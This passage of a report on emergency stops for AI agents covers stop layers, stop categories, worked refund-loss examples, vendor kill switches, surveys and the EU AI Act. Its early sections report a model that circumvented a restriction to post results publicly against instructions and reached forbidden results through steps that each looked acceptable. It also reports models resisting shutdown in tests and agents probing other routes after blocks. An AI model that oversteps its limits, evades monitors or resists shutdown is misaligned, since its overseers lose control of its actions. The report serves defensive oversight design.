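On 20 July, the day it connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published an account of a more successful intervention, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The account concerns an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. A few employees were using the model under supervision when it began to do things that the company's tests hadn't predicted.

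In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The task's public rules called for posting them on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model spent an hour getting past a restriction to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same competition cite it.

OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring it, the company turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs, and gave staff a clearer view of what the model had done during a session. Failure to retain instructions may also have contributed to the loss of Yue's emails.

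The main addition was a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions. Approving actions one at a time had failed because the model could reach a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who examines it and decides whether to continue. The pause gives the user time to think before anything else happens, which Knight's staff never had. A false alarm causes only a short interruption.

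Before the restart, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than the old ones, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed command would have ended every process the model was allowed to end. It did no damage only because it timed out before running, so that rating partly reflects luck.

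Some weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. It gave no dates for the pause and no figures for how often the monitor intervenes, so outsiders can't calculate how long people took to notice or to stop the model. Still, the restart was much more careful than the one on 7 July, when the company fixed a known weakness and carried on. A business can follow the same order by pausing the agent, turning the failure into a test, replaying it with the new controls, and then restoring limited access.

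Protection can also be uneven within one company. OpenAI said its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research tests. The hacking agents therefore ran with less supervision than the long-running model, even though their task was more dangerous.

### The cases side by side, and the missing successes

| Case | Time until someone noticed | Time from noticing to stopping | How it ended | What remained afterwards |
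|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Almost none, after 89 minutes of unread warnings | About 45 minutes | Staff halted the orders after a failed repair | Unwanted shares and a $460 million loss |
| Replit, 2025 | After the deletion | No time to stop it | The deletion finished | Little, because the restore worked |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | Almost none | As long as it took to reach the computer | Yue killed the processes | Deleted emails |
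| Hugging Face, as the victim | About two days | Little, once it had identified the intrusion | Hugging Face cut off access | Copied code and data |
| Hugging Face, from OpenAI's side | Eight days until the alert, nine until OpenAI knew of the link | Over five and a half hours until the first stops | OpenAI ended the tests, then shut down the models | Accounts, keys and one overlooked model version |
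| Medicare portal, 2026 | One to three months | Not applicable by then | Discovery after the event | Late notice to the government |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Undated | Undated | OpenAI paused access, then restored it with monitoring | Results that others had already copied |

These cases became public for reasons that have little to do with how typical they are. A regulator investigated Knight because its orders had moved share prices across the market. Lemkin and Yue had large audiences and posted about what had happened to them. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. A small firm whose agent sends 200 wrong invoices has no regulator investigating it and has good reason to keep quiet.

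Most of the accounts also come from the people responsible. OpenAI wrote the chronology of its own response, and METR's investigation didn't cover that response. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and believes OpenAI redacted nothing important beyond what the report notes. But OpenAI could remove non-public information, and METR acknowledges that it made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside researchers to establish which safeguards were active in such incidents and whether the planned fixes would address the causes. A full investigation could take months, so METR also suggests shorter ones to publish the basic facts sooner.

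Incident databases can introduce errors. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) has an AI-written summary in which the agent "ignored" Yue's commands. That may be true of her requests to stop, but Yue believes the original instruction was lost. A researcher counting ignored instructions in the database would misclassify this case.

The largest gap in incident reports is that they leave out the stops that worked. When a manager halts an agent after one wrong order, nobody writes a report. The failure rate of stops therefore can't be calculated from incident reports alone. Suppose a database contains five cases in which a stop came too late. If 50 other stops came in time, stops fail about 9% of the time, but if 5,000 did, they fail about 0.1% of the time.

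A business can collect the missing figures itself by recording, for every real or practice stop, when the first sign of trouble appeared, when someone decided to stop the agent and when the agent took its last action. It needs a fair number of these records, because if the shop's manager runs 20 drills and the stop works each time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

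## Engineering practice: where an emergency stop should sit

An emergency stop can fail even when the manager presses it in time, because it may act on the wrong part of the system. The kitchenware shop's manager could type a message to the refund agent, halt the harness, cancel the agent's access to the payment company, shut down the machine it runs on, or ask the model's provider to cut it off. Each of these halts some activity and leaves the rest running. In NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*, Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sees room for emergency overrides at different layers but doesn't expect a single switch to solve the problem.

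### Five places where a stop can act

The table runs from the agent outwards. The speeds are rough, since they depend on how a company has built its system.

| Where the stop acts | What it halts | What can keep running | Speed | Who can use it | Does it need the agent's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the agent | Whatever the agent agrees to stop | Everything, if the agent misreads the message | Seconds to minutes, with no guarantee | Anyone who can write to the agent | Yes |
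| Harness | New requests to the model and to tools | Programs the agent has started, queued payments | Seconds | The manager, from her dashboard | No, unless the agent can alter the harness |
| Credentials and gateway | Access to particular tools or models | The agent itself, and anything with another key | Seconds, if services check every request | Whoever manages the accounts | No |
| Machine and network | Everything on that machine or connection | Copies elsewhere, work that outside services have accepted | Seconds to minutes | IT staff or the cloud company | No, unless the agent has spread to other machines |
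| Model provider | Use of the model by one customer or by everyone | Queues, ordinary software, agents on other models | Depends on the provider's response | The provider | No |

An emergency stop shouldn't rely on the agent's cooperation. A typed request to stop can fail, as Summer Yue's did when OpenClaw was deleting her emails. AllMind's *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* reports that some models have resisted shutdown in tests. Messages are better for changes that can wait, such as telling the agent to take no new claims after six o'clock.

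A harness stop prevents the model's requests from being carried out, but it doesn't automatically stop work already started outside the harness. If the agent has started a program that emails 500 customers, the program may run to the end unless the harness shuts it down too. The harness should also run under an account that the agent can't change. Otherwise, an agent with permission to edit files could disable the stop, perhaps by accident.

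The harness can also block one kind of action and leave the rest alone. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tests this on simulated customer-service agents for an airline. Normally, the agents' tool for cancelling a ticket needs only the ticket number. In the guarded version, it also needs the customer's ID, and software blocks the cancellation if the ticket doesn't belong to that customer, even if the customer has persuaded the model to attempt it.

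Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, favours giving each agent its own identity, with permissions only for its task. The shop's manager could then cancel the refund agent's credential (the key or password that lets it use the payment service) while the purchasing agent carries on. If all three agents share one credential, cancelling it stops all three.

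Withdrawing an agent's access may also take effect late. Wright (2026) warns that permissions go stale when a system checks them only at start-up. An agent that logged in at nine might then keep paying refunds after the manager withdrew its access at ten. Wright was commenting on the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in five countries.

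Several security companies now sell stops at this layer as "kill switches". CrowdStrike launched one in November 2026, and DQ Channels reports that it can end a running agent, prevent a relaunch and cut network access. But according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), it currently cuts an agent's access to its models through a gateway, and the controls on computers, cloud services and identities are still to come. CrowdStrike (2026) describes the product as quick control over model access and a foundation for wider containment. MuleSoft's rival product blocks a quarantined agent only at the model gateways where an administrator has installed the kill-switch policy, so an agent with another route to a model could continue. A buyer should therefore ask which routes a switch already covers.

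The effect of a stop also depends on which access the gateway cuts. If it cuts access to the model, the refund agent can't decide on new refunds, but a payment program can still work through those in its queue. If it cuts access to the payment tool, no refund goes out, but the agent keeps running and may look for another way to compensate customers, such as shop credit.

Further out, a company can shut down the machine or disconnect it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises companies to run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what they can reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* explains that the NCSC also wants companies to separate the agent from the service that runs its model where possible. Staff can then cut the link between the two. DIGIT describes the NCSC's four-level scale for network restrictions,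 which ranges from unrestricted access to a locally hosted model with no external network. At the strictest level, the model is on site, so disconnecting the building from the internet wouldn't halt the agent, and staff would have to shut down the machine.

An agent team may run on several machines, and Axios points out in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that turning off individual servers may not be enough for very capable systems. Cutting the electricity is also unreliable. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports that on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. A company that rents cloud machines doesn't need to cut the power, because it can shut them down from its account.

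A provider's stop can affect far more users than anyone intended. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, as Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts. A business with agents on those models would have lost them, even in the middle of a task. But a provider can't stop copies of a model that other people run on their own computers. Nor can it stop an agent whose harness switches to another provider's model when the first one fails, a common precaution against outages.

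For most businesses, one button should therefore both signal the harness, which can bring work in progress to an orderly close, and revoke the agent's credentials in case the harness fails. The company controls both the harness and the credentials, and neither method needs the agent's cooperation. If the agent has got past both, the backup is to shut down the machine or the network.

### Cutting the power or braking first

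IEC 60204-1, the international standard for machines' electrical equipment, has three stop categories, which differ in when the machine loses power. For an AI agent, the equivalent of losing power is losing its running process, credentials and network connection.

| Category | What happens to a machine | Equivalent for an agent | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once and the machine coasts to a halt | The process ends and all access disappears at once | An attacker controls the agent, or it is getting round its limits |
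| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then the power goes off | The harness takes no new work, completes or cancels the action in progress, then withdraws access | The agent is making costly mistakes |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | The harness pauses the agent but keeps its session and access | Someone wants to ask a question or check a suspicion |

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1. Category 2 leaves the power on, so the machine could start again, as could a paused agent with working credentials. Category 2 is useful for everyday supervision, but the manager shouldn't treat it as an emergency stop.

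Cutting the power isn't always the safest way to stop a machine. A heavy saw blade can spin for longer if it coasts without power than if the motor brakes it. The refund agent has a similar problem if an emergency stop kills its process after it sends a payment but before it records the refund. When the agent restarts, it finds no record of the refund and pays again.

A controlled stop has to be independent of whatever went wrong. If the manager asks the refund agent to "finish up", it may issue the next 60 refunds as part of finishing. The harness should carry out the closing steps instead, with a time limit of perhaps ten seconds. If it hasn't finished by then, a separate program cancels the credentials, which makes it a category 0 stop. Since the harness starts nothing new in those ten seconds, the delay costs the shop one refund at most.

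### What a safe state means for an agent

It is harder to see whether an agent has stopped than whether a machine has, because an agent's work is often spread across other companies' systems. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, a dashboard can show no activity while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. The shop therefore has to define a separate safe state for each kind of unfinished work.

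Payments in flight are those the agent has sent but the payment company hasn't confirmed. Stopping the agent may not cancel them, so someone has to find out whether each payment is pending or complete and whether the payment company can still stop it. The payments are in a safe state when no new ones can go out and staff know what happened to every one already sent. If the harness gives each refund its own reference number, the payment company can recognise a repeat and refuse it. After a stop, the harness should look up any unconfirmed refund before it sends anything again.

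Queued messages should be held rather than deleted or sent as a batch, because they include both ordinary delivery updates and wrong promises. The manager also needs a list of customers who have already received a wrong promise, because the shop will have to write to them.

An emergency stop has to suspend scheduled jobs, which are easy to overlook because a separate program usually starts them. If the manager stops the purchasing agent at six in the evening, the scheduler may still start a new copy at two in the morning to place the nightly stock order. Some schedulers also run missed jobs when they resume, so a three-night stop could end with three stock orders at once unless someone clears the backlog first.

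Sub-agents are agents that another agent has started to do part of its job. If the harness ends only the agent that started them, they may keep running. If it ends the sub-agents first, the agent that started them may replace them. So the harness should block new agents, then end all the existing ones, then check that none is left. A sub-agent with its own copy of a key can keep using it until the shop cancels that key too.

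### What each stop would save

In a hypothetical incident, the refund agent misreads a recall notice for one batch of pans and starts refunding every order from the past year. It pays 20 wrong refunds a minute at €50 each, the most it can pay per refund without approval. When the manager notices after ten minutes, 200 refunds worth €10,000 have gone out and another 60 are in a queue. A separate program sends 20 refunds a minute from the queue to the payment company, and the agent adds new ones at the same rate.

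Suppose the manager reacts immediately, the agent takes two minutes to read and obey a typed request, a harness stop is instant, and the payment company takes a minute to stop accepting a cancelled credential. The alternative is an automatic limit of €500 an hour, about twice what the shop refunds in its busiest hour.

| Stop | Wrong refunds paid after she notices | Total loss | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
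| Typed request that the agent obeys | 100 | €15,000 | No queue |
| Harness stop that halts only the agent | 60 | €13,000 | No queue |
| Harness stop that also freezes the queue | 0 | €10,000 | 60 refunds on hold |
| Cancelled payment credential | 20 | €11,000 | A running agent and a growing queue |
| Automatic limit of €500 an hour | 0 until the limit resets | €500 | A running agent and 250 refunds on hold |

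If the agent ignores the typed request, the shop loses another €1,000 every minute. Freezing the queue saves €3,000 compared with halting only the agent, so a harness stop should do both. But a stop that waits for the manager cannot prevent the loss of the first €10,000.

If the payment program keeps rejected refunds and retries them, they pile up after the credential is cancelled for as long as the agent runs. Ten minutes after the credential stops working, the queue holds 260 refunds, and restoring access would pay out €13,000. The manager has to halt the agent and clear the queue before restoring access.

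An hourly limit has weaknesses too. If a €500 limit resets on the hour and the fault starts at 2:55, the agent can spend €1,000 by 3:05. Over an eight-hour night with nobody watching, it can spend €4,000. In the talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Anthropic engineer Malhotra (2026) recommends budgets that refill over time. With a budget of €500 that refills by €100 an hour, the agent could spend at most €1,300 over the same night. Malhotra would also limit the rate of every write, meaning every action that changes something. A spending limit does not stop an agent from sending 5,000 wrong emails.

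### How much to stop, and what should trigger it

A stop can cover one agent, a team or everything the company runs. In *AI Kill Switches*, CSET researchers Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) warn that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage. For example, a company can disconnect a single chip or a whole data centre, and block one network address or many. The researchers suggest that whoever orders a stop should know where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to verify that it worked.

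Their advice is for policymakers, but a company can prepare most of the answers in advance. During an incident, there may be no time to look for the narrowest measure. If stopping all three of the shop's agents for an hour costs €120 in lost sales and the fault costs €1,000 a minute, the manager should spend no more than about seven seconds working out which agent is faulty. It is better to stop all three and restart the other two afterwards.

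A large company can't do this so easily. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot notes that big organisations run thousands of models, agents and services on shared infrastructure. He wants them to be able to revoke access to one system without affecting the others. JetStream Security claims, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*, that its switch revokes only the faulty agent's access and that staff can reverse the action. This is plausible where each agent has its own permissions, but the announcement reports no independent test.

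Stopping one agent in a team can also cause new problems. If the manager stops only the refund agent, the message agent may keep promising refunds that nobody will pay. A sensible default is to stop all the agents that hand work to one another and leave running any that share neither tasks nor credentials with them.

CrowdStrike's switch needs an authorised administrator to trigger it. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that another vendor, Trust3 AI, also offers an automatic trigger, which fires when an agent's security score falls below a set level. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga objects that it is hard to know in time which agent to stop. He has a competing business, but the invented refunds support his point, because most of the loss came before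 the manager noticed anything.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for checking severe alerts would be too slow for the shop, which would lose €30,000 in that time. When harm builds up that fast, the harness should pause the agent before people investigate. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told members of Congress it is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe misalignment. Sherlock suggests monitoring the gateway for sudden spikes in requests, unusually large downloads and repeated refusals of permission. The manual stop is still necessary for problems nobody wrote a rule for, such as an agent that has started insulting customers.

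Credentials can also be set to expire unless someone renews them, which Sherlock recommends so that agents don't run forever. This would have little effect on the refund incident, because a credential that lasts 15 minutes still allows up to €15,000 of wrong refunds. It is more useful against forgotten agents, such as an unlisted one set up by a former employee. If software renews the credential automatically, however, the forgotten agent keeps its access. A person should have to renew it, but only weekly or monthly, because someone who has to do it more often will soon stop checking.

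### False alarms, and redirecting instead of halting

Every automatic trigger sometimes halts an agent that is doing nothing wrong. Suppose the shop recalls a product and owes 30 customers €38 each. The €500 limit stops the agent after 13 refunds, and the other 17 customers have to wait for the manager. If each false alarm like this costs €60 in the manager's time and annoyed customers, and the limit prevents one €9,500 loss a year, the limit saves money as long as there are fewer than about 158 false alarms a year, or three a week.

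Oversensitive safeguards can make an agent almost useless. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested several on simulated robots. The agent completed 64.77% of the safe tasks with no safeguard, 63.76% with AgentSpec, which had a false alarm rate of 3.36%, and only 11.33% with RoboSafe, which blocked most aggressively. The pattern, though not the percentages, probably carries over to refunds, because a long job gives a safeguard many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly halts 1% of steps, about 39% of 50-step jobs will stop before they are finished.

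The security company Check Point proposes redirecting agents in many of these cases, the Finnish technology site ETN reports. It distinguishes agents hijacked by an attacker from agents that pursue their task too eagerly. It would halt a hijacked agent automatically and at once, because people can't react fast enough. For overeager agents, which it considers much more common, it would compare each planned action with the original task, block dangerous ones and offer a safe alternative. It adds that users may try to bypass safeguards that interrupt their work too readily.

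In Check Point's own trial, redirecting prevented attacks about as well as blocking dangerous actions, and redirected agents finished their tasks almost as often as agents without any safeguard. ETN gives no figures, and the trial took place in a research setting. The trial compared redirecting with blocking single actions, so it doesn't show how either compares with shutting an agent down. The reported result concerns attacks, whereas Check Point recommends redirecting mainly for agents that nobody has attacked.

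Like Claude Code's auto mode, *OSGuard* (2026) uses a second model to check each action and explain any block to the agent. It also blocks actions unrelated to the task. *MirrorGuard* (2026) corrects the agent's reasoning before the agent chooses an action. That requires access to the reasoning, which a business that rents its model may not have.

A false alarm wastes much less work if it redirects the agent instead of stopping it. With a 1% false-alarm rate per step, a 50-step job loses half a step on average, because the agent only has to revise the action. Redirecting would have helped with the saucepans, where the harness could have blocked the fourth identical order and told the agent to check whether the supplier had accepted the first three. It would probably have failed with the mass refunds, because each refund was within the limit and looked like ordinary work. Only the number of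 refunds was suspicious, so catching them requires counting them or setting a budget for them.

An agent can also respond to a block by trying another route, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face. A harness that redirects an agent should therefore halt it after a few blocks in a row.

### Should a company put the stop first?

In August 2026, the NCSC published interim advice on agents, with formal guidance to follow. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports the NCSC's view that a company should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. According to Gulf News, the NCSC says that emergency controls may need to not only end the agent's own processes but also restrict network access and break the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts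 on its own*, stresses that the NCSC starts earlier, with how much autonomy an agent needs, and tells companies not to rely on safety features inside the model.

In an essay that November, Matt Garman, the head of AWS, put more emphasis on everyday controls than on an emergency stop. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* quotes his comparison with cars, whose emergency brake is a last resort behind the ordinary brakes and steering. He wants engineers to control what a system can do regardless of what runs inside it. He says an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. He also calls for continuous monitoring and for stress tests of the controls.

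AWS has a commercial interest in this argument. *'Get the foundation right'* (Moore, 2026) reports that Garman also urged companies to be bold in deploying AI. About a week later, AWS launched identity controls for agents and sub-agents, according to *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic, which also sells agents, similarly argues for controlling an agent's environment to cap its "blast radius", the most damage it could do.

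Garman and the NCSC agree that the limits belong outside the model, but differ over how much weight to give the case where those limits fail. The invented refunds support Garman's view, because the spending limit kept the loss to €500 while the best manual stop allowed €10,000. They also show that his upper bound on permissions is too generous for a shop. The manager may refund any amount, so an agent with all her permissions could have made every one of those payments and larger ones.

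The NCSC has the better argument about surprises, because a limit covers only harm that someone foresaw. OpenAI, for example, believed it had cut its hacking agents off from the internet. The NCSC's advice on links also covers an agent that has kept a program running after the harness stopped the agent. But a sudden disconnection can leave payments in an unknown state, and CSET's concern about side effects applies most when a government or a provider orders the disconnection. The June shutdown affected far more users than it was aimed at.

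A business with little money should build the limits first, since they work before anyone notices a problem. It still needs a stop that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation before it lets an agent pay money or write to customers. For the shop this needn't be expensive, because the payment company and the model provider both let the manager cancel a key. She and her deputy both need to know where to do it.

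### Restarting, and practising the stop

Restarting the agents should take more authority than stopping them. A needless stop loses the shop perhaps an hour's business, but a premature restart can release everything in the queue. Anyone who works there should be able to press the stop button, as on Toyota's line, but only the manager or her deputy should be able to restart the agents. Gulf News advises companies to assign both roles before an incident. IT Brew raises the harder question of who decides if the agent is part of an outside vendor's software. The shop should settle that in its contract with the vendor.

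Before the restart, the manager accounts for every payment, corrects the queue, checks the schedule and makes sure the cause is gone. She then starts the refund agent with a smaller budget, say €100 for the first day, so that if the fault returns, the agent issues only two wrong refunds before the budget runs out.

A stop drill tests whether all this works. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for organisations to tell an agent to stand down, then check that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. They should do this before giving agents access to real systems, and with the agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what they do together, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

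The shop can run its drill on a test account at the payment company. The manager queues 100 fake refunds, presses the stop when about half have gone out, and counts the payments in the payment company's records, not on her own dashboard. She tries the cancelled key to see whether it still works, and checks again the next morning in case a scheduled job has started a new agent. She should also test each layer with the others switched off, because if the harness stop works every time, she may never find out that cancelling the key does nothing.

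In one drill she should be unreachable, so her deputy has to find the controls and log in alone. Malhotra recommends testing recovery too. After the restart, the payment company's records should show each of the 100 customers once. If a customer appears twice, the reference numbers aren't preventing repeat payments, and the shop should fix them before it uses the stop on real refunds.

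## What companies have in place and what the law requires

The shop's drill measures how long a stop takes, but most published figures on other companies come from surveys that ask managers what they could do. The sponsors of these surveys usually sell tools for managing or securing agents. The laws and bills are easier to verify, but many of them apply only to the developers of large models, not to businesses that use agents.

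### How fast companies say they can stop an agent

Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 900 senior technology leaders, 600 in the US and 300 in the UK. Only 6% could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour, but 58% had already had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident. Even if the whole 6% belongs to that 58%, about nine in ten of the companies that have had to revoke access can't do it within an hour. Without a spending limit, the kitchenware shop's refund fault would cost €60,000 in an hour.

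Other surveys give higher figures. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), nearly two thirds of leaders say they can halt an agent immediately. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* asked heads of security how quickly they could cut off a rogue agent. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks on whether companies have a tested way to shut agents down, and ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* covers a Salt Labs survey on automatic stops.

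| Survey | Who answered | What they say they can do | Share | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 1,754 business and government leaders | Immediately halt an agent or revoke its access | 65% | Consulting |
| Okta | Heads of security | Revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes | 26% | Identity software |
| Kiteworks, in ITPro | 459 security and compliance professionals | Shut down a running agent in real time by a tested method | 21% at most | Data security software |
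| Salt Labs, in ITPro | More than 380 security and technology professionals | Automatically stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly | 17.5% | Security software |
| Gravitee | 900 senior technology leaders | Revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour | 6% | Agent management software |

The gap between 6% and 65% is too large to be chance, because random samples of these sizes would put each figure within about two percentage points of the truth. Differences in wording explain some of it. EY counts companies that can either halt an agent or revoke its access, while Gravitee counts only those that can revoke access. A company might be able to stop an agent with one click but need a day to find every key the agent holds. Kiteworks asked for a tested method, which excludes companies that have never tried their stop button.

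Gravitee's figure for revoking access within an hour is less than a quarter of Okta's figure for doing so within minutes. It should be the higher of the two, since anyone who can revoke access within minutes can also do it within an hour. The difference in wording therefore hardly explains the gap. The two groups of companies may differ, or their managers may have understood "revoking access" differently. Neither figure is safe to use as a general rate. Together, the surveys suggest that most companies have some way to stop an agent, but far fewer have tested it or made it automatic.

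The sponsors also have a reason to prefer alarming results. EY's 65% is reassuring, but in its press release EY emphasises that only 6% of organisations can monitor most or all of their agents, detect their errors and recover from them. This figure is unrelated to Gravitee's 6%. Those organisations report larger savings, though EY acknowledges that this is only a correlation. Well-run companies may simply have both better controls and larger savings.

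Revoking access quickly helps only once someone has noticed the problem. In a survey by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, sponsored by the agent security vendor Zenity, 58% of organisations needed five hours or longer to detect and respond to an incident. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) covers research by the security company Delinea, in which fewer than one in five organisations detected in real time their latest case of an agent exceeding its scope.

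Incident counts are a poor measure of how good a company's controls are. In Gravitee's survey, financial firms had the strongest controls and also the most incidents, with 66% reporting one. They may give agents riskier work, or they may notice problems that other companies miss. EY found that 99% of organisations had an issue or near miss within a year, but this includes wrong actions that the organisation blocked before they had any effect. By that definition, the shop has an issue each time its refund limit blocks a wrong refund.

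### Lists of agents, and the names they work under

Few companies have the up-to-date list they would need to stop all their agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 21% of organisations keep a register of their agents that updates in real time, another 32% have one that doesn't, and 8% have none. The survey had 285 respondents and ran in September and October 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance discloses that Strata, an identity software company, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

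Cutting off a single agent is easier if it has its own identity, but only 17% of the companies in Gravitee's survey give each agent one. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organizations couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's.

Records from companies' own systems support the same conclusion, and they don't depend on what managers believe. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) describes data from customers of Nudge Security, which sells tools for finding such agents. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median number was seven. The agents often ran on the login or key of the employee who built them, so their actions appeared in the logs under that employee's name. If the shop's refund agent used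 the manager's login, cancelling that login in an emergency would lock her out too.

Many agents also keep their access after people stop using them. The security company Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that about 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run in 60 days. A quarterly schedule may explain some of these, but not the 44% that hadn't run in 180 days. About a quarter of the inactive agents would still start on an unsigned request from outside the organisation. The agents all belonged to customers of a company that looks for this problem, so the rates may be lower elsewhere.

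After an incident, staff need to find out what the agent did. One in eight companies in Gravitee's survey can fully reconstruct an agent's actions from 30 days earlier. Salt Labs found that the same share, 12.5%, can consistently trace an instruction through every agent and tool to its result. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 49% can audit every agent action, but again the questions differ. The shop, for example, might be able to look up every refund its agent paid without being able to tell which customer message led to each one.

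Responsibility is often unclear too. Gravitee's *2.4 million AI agents operating at major firms with no human oversight* (2026) found that 7% of companies had made one named person responsible for their agents, and that a third of agents ran with no human in the loop. It puts the number of such agents in the US and UK at 2,445,553, which is more precise than a poll of 750 technology executives can support. Some agents hardly need a human in the loop, such as those that only look up opening hours.

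### Evidence from outside the security industry

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 prominent agents had published about them. The researchers also invited the developers to comment. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether a customer could follow the agent's individual steps. They found no documented way to stop several agents that act on their own. On some business platforms, the only documented option was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole system.

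A control may exist even if its documentation is missing. Some developers explain such features only to paying customers, and products have changed since the review. But a manager who can't find the instructions for a stop button can't plan how to use it, so the shop should ask its supplier for them before buying.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it has an interest in the results, but it has less to gain from finding that companies lack a particular control.

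Because of this growth, survey answers from autumn 2025 describe companies that had fewer agents to keep track of. Some surveys also include companies that are still trying agents out. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and only 33% of the organisations limit agents to the access their tasks need. Some of these organisations were only evaluating agents, and a company with one agent in a trial may not have needed such limits yet.

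### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The article lists what those people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in the table are for an agent that monitors employees' attendance and recommends warnings, like Luna in San Francisco.

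| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | Know that the agent may lose track of the attendance policy |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Read the attendance record before the recommendation |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know whether "late" means one minute or thirty |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Withdraw a warning |
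| Intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state" | Stop the agent without losing records or sending half of a batch of warnings |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of a high-risk system to match its risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The article sets no time limit for a stop, so a regulator could accept a slower stop for a system that issues attendance warnings than for one that controls machinery. It also doesn't require a person to approve each action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two qualified people must confirm a match from these systems before anyone acts on it.

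Most business agents fall outside Article 14. The high-risk uses listed in the Act include recruitment, decisions about promotion or dismissal, monitoring employees' performance, and credit scoring of individuals. Refunds and stock orders are not on the list. An agent that decided which of the shop's customers were creditworthy enough to pay by instalments would probably be high-risk, but one that only looked for payment fraud would not. Mona, the café agent, would probably be high-risk if it assessed the baristas' work.

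Under Article 26, a business that uses a high-risk system must monitor it, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the business has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

A business can also take on the provider's duties without meaning to. Under Article 25, a company that puts a general-purpose agent to a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the shop's manager told her message agent to grade employees, she could become responsible for designing the oversight that Article 14 requires.

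These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

### US bills on stopping AI

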